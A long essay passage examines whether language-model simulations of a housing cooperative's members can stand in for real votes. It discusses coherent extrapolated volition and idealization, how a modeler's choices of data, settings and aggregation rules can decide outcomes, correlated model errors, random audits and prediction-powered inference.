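This supports Leike's expectation that recorded discussions would make simulations more faithful. A twin whose opinion never changed would also do fairly well on this measure, because people's opinions converged so little. But the fine-tuned twins did move towards their partners' positions, and their shifts were more like people's than those of the untrained twins, which overreacted. Chuang and colleagues report that there were still errors in predicting individual changes of opinion, and that all errors were larger when twins answered one another's invented messages than when they answered real ones. The groups also never had to decide anything, so there was no verdict to predict. Jarrett and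 colleagues' fine-tuned stand-ins covered even less of a discussion, because each wrote only one criticism for an absent participant.

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, trained models on meetings that led to decisions. They turned public video recordings of an appeal court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand into transcripts that identify each speaker, about 1.7 million words in all. Fine-tuning made the agents sound much more like the people they played. Crowdworkers shown a short real excerpt beside a simulated one picked the real one 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

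But the simulated meetings often failed to reach a vote. Models without fine-tuning attempted one in 9% to 17% of the cases where they should have, and fine-tuned models did in 30% to 55%. Merrill and Srivastava did not compare the simulated decisions with the real ones, and they leave better checks on decisions to future work. The school-board models drew on 32 recorded meetings, which a cooperative that meets four times a year would need eight years to collect.

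## Whether prediction brings back idealized preferences

The South Korean test was possible because 471 citizens had met in 2017. The housing cooperative will never meet about most of the requests its AI system settles, so the model has to predict the outcome of a hypothetical meeting, and somebody has to specify what that meeting would be like. If the modeler assumes that everyone attends, listens patiently and has read the building's insurance policy, the model predicts what a wiser group than the actual residents would decide. Relying on votes and meetings was supposed to save an AI system from having to guess what people would want if they were wiser.

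### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known plan to act on such guesses is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the goal for a future AI far more intelligent than people. He explains it with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In an ordinary sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky calls that choice Fred's volition.

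The AI would work out what Fred would want if he knew more, had longer to think, and were more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, although Fred has decided on it.

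People change one another's minds, so the AI would also have to predict how they would influence one another as they grew wiser. Coherent extrapolated volition thus contains something like a simulated deliberation among all of humanity. "Coherent" means that the AI looks for agreement among people's volitions. It would consider how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%.

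Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation goes by how hard its result would be to explain to the person as they are now. The table applies his scale to the cooperative.

| Distance | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The actual decision | The members vote to allow the hospital sublet |
| Short | People would readily agree once somebody explained it | They would refuse if they knew that the insurance excludes sublets |
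| Medium | They would agree only after long education and argument | After a year of studying the city's housing shortage, they would welcome subtenants |
| Long | They could not understand it at all | A rule about the roof that makes no sense to any of them |

### What a real vote avoids

Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering in others' lives "for their own good". He thought that if the friend had heard the argument and still disagreed, that settled the matter, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow people's volition while they protest. He wanted different precautions for a superintelligent AI, because he thought one that simply obeyed a person's dangerous wishes would be as deadly as a gun.

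A vote has a distance of zero because it records what the members decide, even if they are ignorant or bad-tempered. Nobody has to say what better versions of them would have wanted, so a vote avoids the value judgements that extrapolation requires. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, concedes that even phrases like "know more" seem value-laden, and advises against making extrapolated volition the goal of the first such AI. Yudkowsky objected to direct voting because people's decisions don't match their volitions, but he expected the AI to give way to direct voting once people had grown wise enough.

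### The meeting that never happens

A reader commenting on *Alignment do what I would have wanted you to do*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, congratulated the author on reinventing coherent extrapolated volition for a single person. One can make the same complaint about predicted verdicts. A verdict that nobody has reached depends on who would have attended, what they would have been told and how long they would have talked. The modeler must fix these conditions. If she makes them better than the group's own practice, she is idealizing, and a cooperative that asked for its own verdict may instead get what an idealized version of it would decide.

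The verdict often depends on the conditions. In the hospital sublet case, the members refuse over the telephone, consent after meeting the woman, and would refuse again if they knew about the insurance. But if 95 of the 100 members would let a neighbour keep his treadmill, no twelve members drawn from the group could start with a majority against him, because only five oppose him. Discussion also doesn't always change the balance much. On the South Korean panel, the split between the two sides barely moved.

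Running present simulations under several conditions and checking whether the answer changes is a poor way to find the sensitive cases. In most of the simulated Korean debates, agents reached the same lopsided majority whether or not they heard one another. A modeler could therefore conclude from this test that discussion hardly matters on a question where it matters a great deal to people.

The modeler may not have to choose the conditions, because she can often measure them. Suppose the minutes of the last twelve meetings show that between 30 and 45 members came, that the manager read each request aloud, and that the discussion took about ten minutes. The modeler can copy these conditions, draw members for each run according to how often they attend, and leave out the insurance policy if nobody ever reads it. She can't do this when there is no practice to copy. For example, no society regularly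 convenes minipublics on which jokes a chatbot may tell, so anyone who predicts such a minipublic's verdict has to invent the conditions.

The model can also idealize members' preferences unintentionally, because digital twins tend to know more than the people they represent. Even if a modeler copies the cooperative's meetings exactly, the simulated members may be too well informed. For a cooperative using today's models, this is probably a bigger danger than a modeler who idealizes members on purpose, because it doesn't show in the settings.

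Improving on the group's practice is idealization by definition, but how much harm it does depends on how far the improved practice is from the real one. Here, one sentence would be enough to show the members why the insurance matters. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, defends a similar limit for individuals: what a fully informed version of me could reasonably want me to want depends on what it could reliably convey to me. By that standard, a verdict the board could explain on a notice in the hallway is much easier to defend than one that would take a year of seminars to explain. Still, the board would have to ask the real members to be sure whether they would readily agree.

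### Leike's simulated people

Leike presents his plan as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but he does not propose the full version, which would need to simulate people's intellectual and moral progress before it happens. He would let real people change their minds first, and accepts the drawback that this limits moral progress to human speed. He also contrasts his plan with the moral parliament, a thought experiment in which delegates for different moral theories negotiate, and says he wants to imitate how real people approach a problem, not to represent abstract ideals.

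Elsewhere in the same essay he considers several ways to improve the simulated people. They could work harder for a compromise than ordinary people would bother to. They could join discussions that the real people would find very uncomfortable, and cooperate with groups they would normally avoid. The developer could give the model more computing time and ask it to play someone cleverer, more thoughtful and more engaged. In the long run, each participant's stand-in could be an AI system much more intelligent than a human but closely aligned with that participant.

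Leike acknowledges that making simulated people more cooperative makes the simulation less faithful. He also observes that people's values tend to change when they get more education and learn to think more critically. He considers how to make simulated people better at deliberating without changing their values to be an unsolved problem of great long-term importance. Even supplying facts is difficult, because someone who knows nothing about a subject may not know what to ask, and whatever she learns first may push her towards one conclusion.

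These changes differ in whether real people could ever show them to be wrong.

| What the simulation assumes | Could a real session check the result? |
|---|---|
| Twelve members, one evening, the manager's usual summary | Yes |
| The same members with an AI research assistant | Yes, if the real members get the same assistant |
| Members who are more willing to compromise than they really are | No |
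| Members who are cleverer but keep their present values | No |
| A participant with a background that no living person has | No |

The core of the plan relies on recordings of real people and checks against real deliberations, and it needs none of the last three assumptions. The plan therefore doesn't have to end in coherent extrapolated volition, but it does make moving in that direction tempting. A developer who finds simulated participants arguing pointlessly can make them more reasonable by editing a prompt, and the results will probably look better.

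### Objections to full information

Philosophers were already arguing about full-information theories of a person's good in the 1990s. Norlin (1995) summarises these theories as roughly equating a person's good with what she would want for her own life if she completely and vividly understood her situation and the lives open to her. Rosati (1995) calls them "Ideal Advisor" accounts and names John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among the philosophers who advanced them.

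Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. A person's outlook changes over time, so her informed selves may give conflicting advice, and it is unclear which she should listen to. To compare two lives properly, an informed self would seemingly have to experience both, but living one first would affect how she saw the other. Making her forget each life before the next would avoid this, but she could not then compare them. And an informed self used to perfect knowledge and experience might find her actual self's condition so limited that she would think that self better off dead.

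Sobel also worries more generally that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). The cooperative example somewhat supports this worry. Its members settle for a trial season of bees partly because they are tired, the meeting has run late, and they will meet one another on the stairs tomorrow. Simulated members with endless patience lack those reasons to compromise and might keep arguing for the permanent hive.

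Rosati asks why the advisor's opinion should have any authority for the person she advises. What is good for someone must connect with what she cares about, and full information might change what she cares about. A person may also hold ideals that conflict with her present motives, and according to Rosati the theory doesn't let her properly ask what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals are part of her motives, so a sound theory can take them into account. This reply helps the theory more than it helps a modeler. If a member gets furious about noise but wants to be a generous neighbour, the modeler has to base her predicted vote on either her temper or her ideal, whereas at a meeting she settles it herself by raising her hand.

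In the LessWrong discussion *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, contributors defended coherent extrapolated volition against Sobel's objections. One pointed out in a long comment that an AI could consult an abstract model of each life without living it, so it would have nothing to forget. Having lived a life also doesn't make someone the best judge of it, since a heroin addict may be convinced that taking heroin is good. Conflicting voices could negotiate in a parliament. The gloomy advisor would see an ordinary life as a terrible loss compared with her own perfect one because people typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. An AI could evaluate lives without that bias. Another contributor thought that such an advisor would recommend improving the person's life, not ending it.

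These replies work fairly well for an AI that nobody has built, but they don't help much with today's language models. Small differences in presentation can affect these models enormously, as the one-line reminder did in the Korean debates. Loeb (1995) thinks that full-information theories fail because they take a causal approach, which looks at the desires that information would produce in people. A simulation has the same weakness, because a fact may change a simulated member's vote either by being a good reason or because of its position in the prompt, and the vote alone doesn't show which.

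The contributors also note that the philosophers wanted to say what a good life is, while coherent extrapolated volition is a practical method. A forecast of an ordinary meeting has an even narrower aim, which is to predict what the members would decide, right or wrong. Sobel's and Rosati's objections apply only when a modeler models improved versions of the members and claims that their verdict is the one that counts. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay by someone long drawn to idealized values, concludes that they are ill-suited to serve as a privileged and authoritative standard unless some strong factual assumptions hold.

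### Forecasts and extrapolations

The best way to answer the charge that a prediction idealizes members' preferences is to ask what would show it to be wrong. "If 35 members met tonight, heard the request and talked for ten minutes, most would vote yes" is a forecast, because the cooperative could hold that meeting and find that most vote no. "If the members were wiser, they would vote yes" is an extrapolation that no meeting could refute, because its defender can always reply that the members who voted no were not yet wise enough.

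A forecast can assume better conditions than usual. The cooperative could hire a facilitator, send everyone the insurance policy and set aside a weekend, and a prediction of what members would decide that weekend would still be a forecast. Deliberative Polls are meetings of roughly this kind. So a modeler can assume better conditions than the group usually has without predicting its coherent extrapolated volition, provided that real members could meet under those conditions.

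Yudkowsky would say that an extrapolation also concerns a fact. He describes the ideal result as the opinion you would hold if somebody inserted new knowledge into your mind, had you think for a year, and let you grow up for fifty years. Perhaps there is such a fact, but nobody can look it up. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he questioned whether the past should have a veto over the future. Most Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, including much of what later generations regard as progress, so a judge's horror would not prove the extrapolation wrong. By contrast, a forecast that the members will vote yes is wrong if they vote no.

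Without real sessions to compare against, the modeler can only judge whether the results look sensible, and that test can mislead her. Arbital warns that if a project took a dozen tries to define coherent extrapolated volition, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. A modeler who adjusts her simulated neighbours until they stop giving embarrassing answers runs the same risk.

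Acting on a forecast can make it impossible to check. If the woman has already sublet her flat and the subtenant was quiet, the members will be answering an easier question at the summer meeting than the one put to the model in spring. To test the model, the cooperative would have to pick some requests at random and put them to the members before anyone acts on, or even mentions, the model's answer. The results would show how far to trust the model on similar requests, though not on very different ones.

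A faithful forecast also repeats the group's mistakes. If nobody at the meeting would have known about the insurance, the correct forecast is yes, and the building gets an uninsured subtenant. The members have asked for box A. The board can prevent this without an extrapolation by sending the policy to the real members. From then on, the model can forecast meetings of people who have read the policy.

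### Verdicts that depend on the draw

Even a session that could really take place may not have one verdict waiting for a forecaster to find. Suppose 55% of a city's residents favour a proposal and the city draws a panel of 25 at random. If the panelists vote as they already intended, the chance of a majority in favour is

P = Σ C(25, j) × 0.55^j × 0.45^(25 − j), summed from j = 13 to 25

which comes to about 69%. A forecaster who knew every resident's opinion, but not which names would come out of the hat, could do no better than to predict approval every time, and would be wrong about 31% of the time. For a panel of 25 from the cooperative's 100 members, with 55 in favour, the chance of a majority is slightly higher, about 72%, because the panel includes a quarter of the membership.

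The table shows how often a random panel from a large population has the same majority as the population.

| Support in the population | Panel of 25 | Panel of 101 | Panel of 471 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 58% | 66% | 81% |
| 55% | 69% | 84% | 99% |
| 60% | 85% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The South Korean panel had 471 members, and 59.2% of those who took a side supported the reactors in the end, so chance in selecting the members is unlikely to explain why six models predicted the opposite. Chance is a much more plausible explanation when the panel is small. Yudkowsky allowed for this kind of uncertainty, which he called spread, and thought that an AI might predict a whole population more reliably than it could predict a single person. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. With support that high, a majority of almost any randomly chosen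 panel of 25 would agree too.

Chance also makes predictors harder to test. Leike prefers to measure how often simulated and real minipublics reach the same decision. A simulation that draws its own 25 people from the city and predicts each of them perfectly will agree with a real panel only about 58% of the time, because two real panels would agree only that often. A standard statistical test would need about fifty real panels to reliably distinguish even the forecaster who always says yes, and is right 69% of the time, from someone tossing a coin. At $200,000 each, those panels would cost $10 million. A better test would score predicted probabilities over many sessions, or compare the predicted level of support with the real one.

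A system that has to act still needs a yes or a no. If it always picks the likelier verdict, it will grant all of a hundred requests that each have 55% support, while real panels of 25 would refuse about 31 of them. This removes the effect of who happens to be drawn for a panel, which most people would call an improvement, so it is itself a small idealization. If the system instead grants each request with a probability of 69%, it refuses about as many as the panels would, though often different ones. The board would then have to tell a woman on her way to hospital that her request was refused because of a random number, although the random selection of a real panel could also have led to a refusal.

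## Whether the person who builds the model ends up deciding

The modeler will usually be the one who chooses whether the cooperative's system always gives the likelier verdict or draws a random number to pick one. She makes many such choices before the system handles its first request. Even if she has no opinion about beehives, she has partly decided the requests if several reasonable choices lead to different verdicts.

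### Five choices

The modeler first chooses whose preferences to model. Suppose 60 of the 100 members return a survey about sublets, and 26 of them would let the woman going into hospital rent out her flat. Of the 40 who never answer surveys, 30 would also agree. A model of the people who replied predicts a refusal by 34 to 26, although all the members together would consent by 56 to 44. The modeler may also have to decide whether the next-door neighbours count for more than members on other floors. Bachmann and colleagues want groups to settle such weights democratically, perhaps through a council that deliberates with expert advice, so that developers cannot override people's views on technical grounds.

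Next she chooses which traits of people and requests to record. If she records how long a sublet lasts but not the reason for it, a hospital stay looks the same as a long holiday. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that the features in their self-driving car data may be contentious. The data include gender and profession, which arguably shouldn't affect who lives, but omit the probability and degree of harm. Details about the people can matter just as much, as demographic facts did on the housing question in the South Korean study.

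Third, she chooses a base model and its settings. This choice can matter a lot. With Pew's twins, the models from OpenAI and Anthropic did well on different questions.

Fourth, she decides what the simulated members will read and which options they will have. In the hospital case, adding the building's insurance policy to what they read changes the result from consent to refusal. In the beehive case, if she lists only "allow" and "refuse", the hive gets a permanent place by 51 votes to 49, and a trial season cannot win even under the Borda count.

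Her last choice is the aggregation rule.

### What the settings alone can do

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much some of these choices can change a result. The first experiment used 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Language models answered the same questions in the role of each person. Cummins varied the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of personal information in the prompt, and whether the questions were asked together or separately. This produced 252 versions of the simulation, most or all of them defensible.

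The two scores had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest to the real figure, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). The same set-up gave 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

With only 85 people, the real figure is uncertain. When Cummins repeatedly split them into two halves, the correlations in the halves typically differed by 0.24, nearly as much as the 0.26 by which the simulations typically missed. A second experiment used 500 people and repeated a well-known 2023 demonstration in which simulated answers had reproduced how Americans' political views and personal traits go together. The match with the real pattern was 0.72 in the original. In the repeat, 53 of the 66 versions gave enough usable answers, and their matches ranged from 0.23 to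 0.84.

A modeler can't simply look up the best settings either. The combination of model, temperature and personal information that did best in the second experiment did worse than about three-quarters of the versions in the first. Both experiments concern survey answers, so they don't show how much a simulated meeting would vary.

### One set of rankings, three winners

As with the beehive, the rule for combining preferences can change the verdict even when every prediction is right. Suppose the cooperative has an empty room, and the model correctly predicts how all 100 members rank three uses for it.

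| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A: café | B: workshop | C: guest room |
| 35 | C: guest room | B: workshop | A: café |
| 25 | B: workshop | C: guest room | A: café |

Under plurality, the café wins with 40 first places. Under the Borda count, the workshop wins with 40 + 35 + 50 = 125 points, ahead of the guest room with 70 + 25 = 95 and the café with 80. In a top-two runoff, the two options with the most first places go to a second vote. The workshop drops out, its 25 supporters vote for the guest room, and the guest room beats the café by 60 votes to 40.

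A modeler who wants a café only has to choose plurality rule. Checking her predictions against the members' real rankings would not expose her, because they are all correct.

If the cooperative's statutes require a runoff, she loses this choice, but she still chooses the data, the traits, the base model and the briefing. She also chooses whether to average the members' models before the vote, which looks purely technical.

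### Averaging before the vote

Suppose 60 members mildly favour a request and 40 strongly oppose it. Relative to refusing, the fitted models value granting it at +1 for each supporter and −3 for each opponent. If the models vote one by one, the request passes by 60 to 40. If the modeler averages them first, as Noothigattu and colleagues do, the result is

(60 × 1 + 40 × (−3)) / 100 = −0.6

and the averaged model refuses. Since the choice of voting rule makes no difference after averaging, a majority vote prescribed by the statutes also produces a refusal. The modeler has applied the rule to the letter and reversed the verdict.

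The fitted values don't necessarily show that the 40 opponents care more, so they may not justify the refusal. The software gives large values to anyone whose answers are consistent, so a decisive member who cares little can outweigh a hesitant one who cares a great deal.

Averaging does not reliably protect minorities either. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer and Heidari (2023) found that when a population has two groups, each with uniform preferences, the minority wins less than its proportionate share of disputes, even if everybody answers honestly. Its share falls as the groups' disagreement grows. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow. If 60 members care only about noise and 40 only about strangers, the arrows are equally long and at right angles. If disputes are spread evenly over all mixtures of the two concerns, the 40 win about 37% of them under the averaged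 model. If the arrows are instead 150 degrees apart, because the groups want nearly opposite things, the 40 win only about 26%.

Members who understand the method can also exaggerate. If the 60 mild supporters answered as though their value were +3, the average would rise to +0.6 and the request would pass. Feffer and Heidari show that the majority wins every dispute if the groups' exaggerations settle into a stable pattern, though they may not settle.

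### When the language model picks the rule

A modeler who doesn't specify a rule for combining people's preferences leaves that choice to the language model. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, published in August 2026, examines how GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus make it. In each task, a model received two people's ratings of five options and had to recommend one option for both. Half of the 2,000 sets of ratings were invented, and the other half came from real people's ratings of films. In 1,200 of the sets, two established rules pick different options. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest.

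In one task, the first person rated options A to E at 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second rated them at 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. Option C had the highest total, 10, but the first person gave it only 1. Option D totaled 8, with 4 from each person. When the models were free to choose, GPT and Qwen recommended C, while Claude recommended D.

The models received each task with each of three different instructions, giving 18,000 responses. When the prompt didn't mention who should choose the rule, the models immediately recommended an option in 93% to 98% of the conflicting cases. When the users kept that choice, the models made a recommendation in only one of 3,600 conflicting cases. They nearly always explained which rule led to which option and asked the users to pick. When the users handed over the choice, the models always made a recommendation, but they differed in which options they favored. The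 table shows how often they recommended the option with the highest total.

| Model | Invented ratings, rule not mentioned | Invented ratings, model told to choose | Film ratings, rule not mentioned | Film ratings, model told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

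A cooperative could not treat these percentages as each model's fixed policy, because repeating an identical prompt changed GPT's recommendation in 8% of cases, Qwen's in 10% and Claude's in 20%. The tasks were also much simpler than a cooperative's decisions, with two people, numerical ratings and no discussion. Still, this kind of discretion is easy to remove, because all three models applied either rule perfectly when the prompt named it. The members only have to choose a rule and make sure the modeler writes it into the prompt.

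### Real meetings have organisers too

A defender of prediction can reply that whoever runs a real meeting also shapes the result. The cooperative's manager decides which requests reach the agenda and how to summarise them. The organisers of a minipublic choose its briefing papers and speakers. A critic therefore has to show that the modeler has more influence than the organiser, or that her influence is harder to correct.

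In some ways, the modeler has more control over the decision than a manager who runs a meeting. If the manager forgets to mention the hospital, the woman can mention it herself, and if the ballot offers only "allow" and "refuse", somebody can propose a trial season. Simulated members can raise only what the language model produces, and the modeler decides whether to act on it. The modeler can also try 66 versions in private and keep the one she likes, whereas the manager gets one meeting, with everybody watching. A trait missing from the model affects every request until somebody notices, while a bad summary spoils only one evening's decision.

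In another way the modeler is easier to supervise than someone who runs a meeting. Her prompts and settings are written down, so anyone who has them can rerun the simulation with a fairer briefing, which isn't possible with a meeting that has already happened.

### Publishing the choices and varying them

That advantage is worth little unless the modeler publishes what she did. Cummins recommends that researchers state beforehand what a simulation is for, which human data they will compare it with, and what will count as success. They should then show the results from every plausible version of the simulation in a graph called a specification curve.

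The cooperative could do this for each doubtful request. If 64 of 66 versions predict that the members would let a neighbour keep his treadmill, it hardly matters which version the modeler prefers. If 35 predict approval and 31 predict refusal, she decides the case by picking one. This check is a useful safeguard and takes little work, but she also decides which versions count as plausible. If every version leaves out the doctor's recommendation, they may all predict a refusal that the members would never have given.

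She could instead keep the version that best predicts the members' past votes, but in a small group a version can easily score well by luck. Suppose each of 66 versions gets 70% of verdicts right, their errors are independent, and the cooperative has 20 old votes to test them on. There is about a 91% chance that at least one version will get 18 or more right and so appear at least 90% accurate, even though it is no better than the others.

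Cummins's remedy is to choose the version using one half of the human data and test it on the other half. This worked fairly well with 500 people, where the chosen version's match with the real pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. It failed with 85 people. The chosen version gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, where the real one was 0.165, but −0.02 in the second half, where the real one was 0.357. A cooperative of 100 members is much closer in size to the second group, though it could improve the test by collecting more votes from each member.

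### Rival modelers

The members could also hire several modelers and compare their predictions. This would probably catch a modeler who secretly wanted a café or made a careless mistake, because the others would have no reason to do the same. It would be less likely to catch errors that come from the base models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so three rivals who each buy the best model available may gain little independence.

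*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of real events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. All three tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

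A standard formula turns such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.77, three modelers with three different suppliers are worth about 1.2 independent ones. At 0.2, a typical figure for people, they would be worth 2.1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running on the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent was right 70.2%.

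These figures may make the models look more alike than they are. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that models agree "too much" only relative to some baseline, and that the usual baseline ignores how hard the questions are. Suppose two models get every easy question right and 40% of the hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Each is right 70% of the time, so the usual baseline predicts that they agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of yes-or-no questions. They actually agree on 76%, even though their errors on the hard questions are independent. Spiro's measure has a related weakness. It subtracts the real outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast, so forecasters who always stay near 50% would have highly correlated errors regardless of how they formed their opinions.

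It is therefore uncertain how much of the agreement comes from shared training data. Spiro suggests it as one cause, along with similar training on human feedback and similar architecture, but did not test the three causes separately. Whatever the cause, the cooperative has a problem because the board can't tell which questions are hard. In the example with easy and hard questions, the two models are right only 31% of the time when they agree on a hard question.

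None of these studies tested predictions of a group's verdict. The replay of the South Korean poll did, and all six models predicted the same wrong verdict. But the models all used the same two summaries, whereas rival modelers would presumably write their own.

Disagreement between rival modelers is more useful than agreement, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. The members would also learn more if the rivals used different kinds of evidence, not just different suppliers. One modeler could run digital twins while another phoned ten members chosen at random. Ten people are a small sample, but there is no reason to expect their answers to be wrong in the same direction as a language model's.

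### Choosing or vetoing the model

Letting the members vote on the model, as they can vote to appoint or dismiss a manager, would give them only partial control over the modeler. They could stop a modeler who ignored them altogether. But they could only accept or reject what she had already built, and they couldn't object to a bad verdict they never heard about.

Bachmann and colleagues don't count the developer among the people whose preferences the system should combine, because the developer decides what the system is. They therefore want the people affected to have a say at each stage of development, including in deciding whether to use AI for the task at all, which data to collect, what the system's goal should be, and whether the finished system is good enough to use. They note that developers can easily cite technical constraints as a reason to disregard the public.

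They would have people set separate minimum requirements for each use before development starts. For a numerical requirement, they suggest procedures based on the median, which limit the effect of extreme answers. Each member of the cooperative could write down what share of real votes the model must predict correctly, and the cooperative would adopt the middle answer. If the middle answer is 85%, a member who wants to block the system gains no more by writing 100% than by writing 90%.

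Bachmann and colleagues also propose ways to test whether members' preferences have the right effect on the finished system. The modeler could remove one member's answers and run the system again. If the member likes the new verdict better, taking part has harmed her. The modeler could also run the system with nobody's preferences. If most members prefer that verdict, collecting their preferences has made things worse. Equal treatment is not a sufficient test, because a system that ignores everybody treats them all alike. The cooperative could add its own test by reversing all members' preferences on a request that nearly everyone supports. If the verdict stays the same, it probably reflects the base model's opinions rather than the members'.

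Bachmann and colleagues have not tried any of this on a real system. They leave open who should count as affected and how people without technical training could form an opinion on technical choices. A hundred residents are unlikely to have views on temperature settings, but they could vote on whose preferences count, whether to average the models, what a fair briefing contains, which aggregation rule to use and how accurate the model must be, and leave the rest to the modeler. If 64 of 66 versions of the model then grant a request, her choice of version has almost no effect on the result. If only 35 do, her choice still decides the request, unless the residents have agreed beforehand how to handle close cases.

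## When to predict and when to ask the group

When the cooperative's members vote in advance on how to handle close cases, they can also decide how many of the system's decisions they will review, which requests it must hand back to them, and when its permission to act on predicted verdicts ends. A vote in spring, for example, could give it permission until summer.

### A random audit

Suppose the system decides 4,500 requests in a quarter by predicting the group's verdict. The manager picks 60 at random, and panels of members decide them again without knowing what the system decided. The panelists should vote privately because, as *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) argues, social influence can distort a public show of hands.

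If the panels disagree with none of the 60 decisions, the members can calculate how bad the system might still be. If panels would reverse a share p of all its decisions, the chance of picking 60 without finding one is (1 − p)^60. That chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

The members can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 4.9%, which is about 220 wrong decisions. The table gives the 95% upper bound for other results, and the time the reviews take at two minutes each.

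| Decisions reviewed | Disagreements | Upper bound on the error rate | Decisions out of 4,500 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 220 | 2 hours |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 345 | 2 hours |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 45 | 10 hours |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 115 | 10 hours |

These figures count every disagreement with the panel as the system's mistake, although a different panel might have agreed with the system. Unlike a button for contesting decisions, an audit also covers decisions that nobody complained about.

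The system could have an error rate below 5% and still get many doubtful requests wrong, because only about 90 of the 4,500 requests are doubtful. A random sample of 60 contains one or two of those. If the system got 45 of the 90 wrong and everything else right, its overall error rate would be 1%, and an audit of 60 decisions would find no mistake 55% of the time.

The manager should therefore sample the doubtful requests separately. If panels review 30 of the 90 and agree with the system every time, the members can be 95% confident that it got no more than seven of the 90 wrong. At ten minutes each, this takes five hours. She still has to sample the requests the system treated as routine, since it may have misclassified a doubtful one. Sampling won't help with the rarest cases. If one member a year asks to run an oxygen machine at night, the sample will usually miss that request, and even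 if it didn't, a single correct answer would prove very little.

### Correcting predictions with a small real sample

An audit measures how often the system is wrong but doesn't correct its predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for correcting an average of many predictions with a few real answers. The basic calculation is an old one from survey statistics, and the paper extends it to many quantities besides averages.

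Suppose a federation of a hundred cooperatives, with 10,000 members, wants a common rule on sublets. A model predicts every member's vote, and 70% of the predicted votes are in favour. The federation also asks 200 randomly chosen members. The model predicted 68% support among these 200, but only 58% of them are really in favour, so it was ten points too high. Subtracting the ten points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 60%. In symbols,

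estimate = (average of f over all N members) − (average of f − Y over the n members asked)

where f is a member's predicted vote, Y is the real vote, and both are 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Starting with the real answers gives the same result. In the sample, 58% were in favour, and the model predicts that the sample is two points less favourable than the whole membership, so the estimate is 58 + 2 = 60%. The model's prediction that 70% of the membership are in favour has no effect by itself. If the model had predicted 90% for the membership and 88% for the sample, the estimate would still be 60%.

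The standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance, is

√( var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N )

where var is the variance. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Suppose the model was wrong about 40 of the 200 people, predicting yes for 30 who said no and no for 10 who said yes. The variance of its errors is then 0.19, and the interval is 60% plus or minus 6.1 points. The 200 answers alone would give 58% plus or minus 6.8, so the predictions are worth about 50 extra interviews.

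If a worse model had been wrong about 60 of the 200 (40 and 20), the interval would have widened to 7.5 points, and the federation would have done better to ignore the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate that when opinion is evenly split and the model errs equally often in both directions, it helps only if it is wrong about fewer than 25% of people. When only 10% are in favour, the limit is roughly 9.5%. Many models of individual votes and survey answers aren't this accurate.

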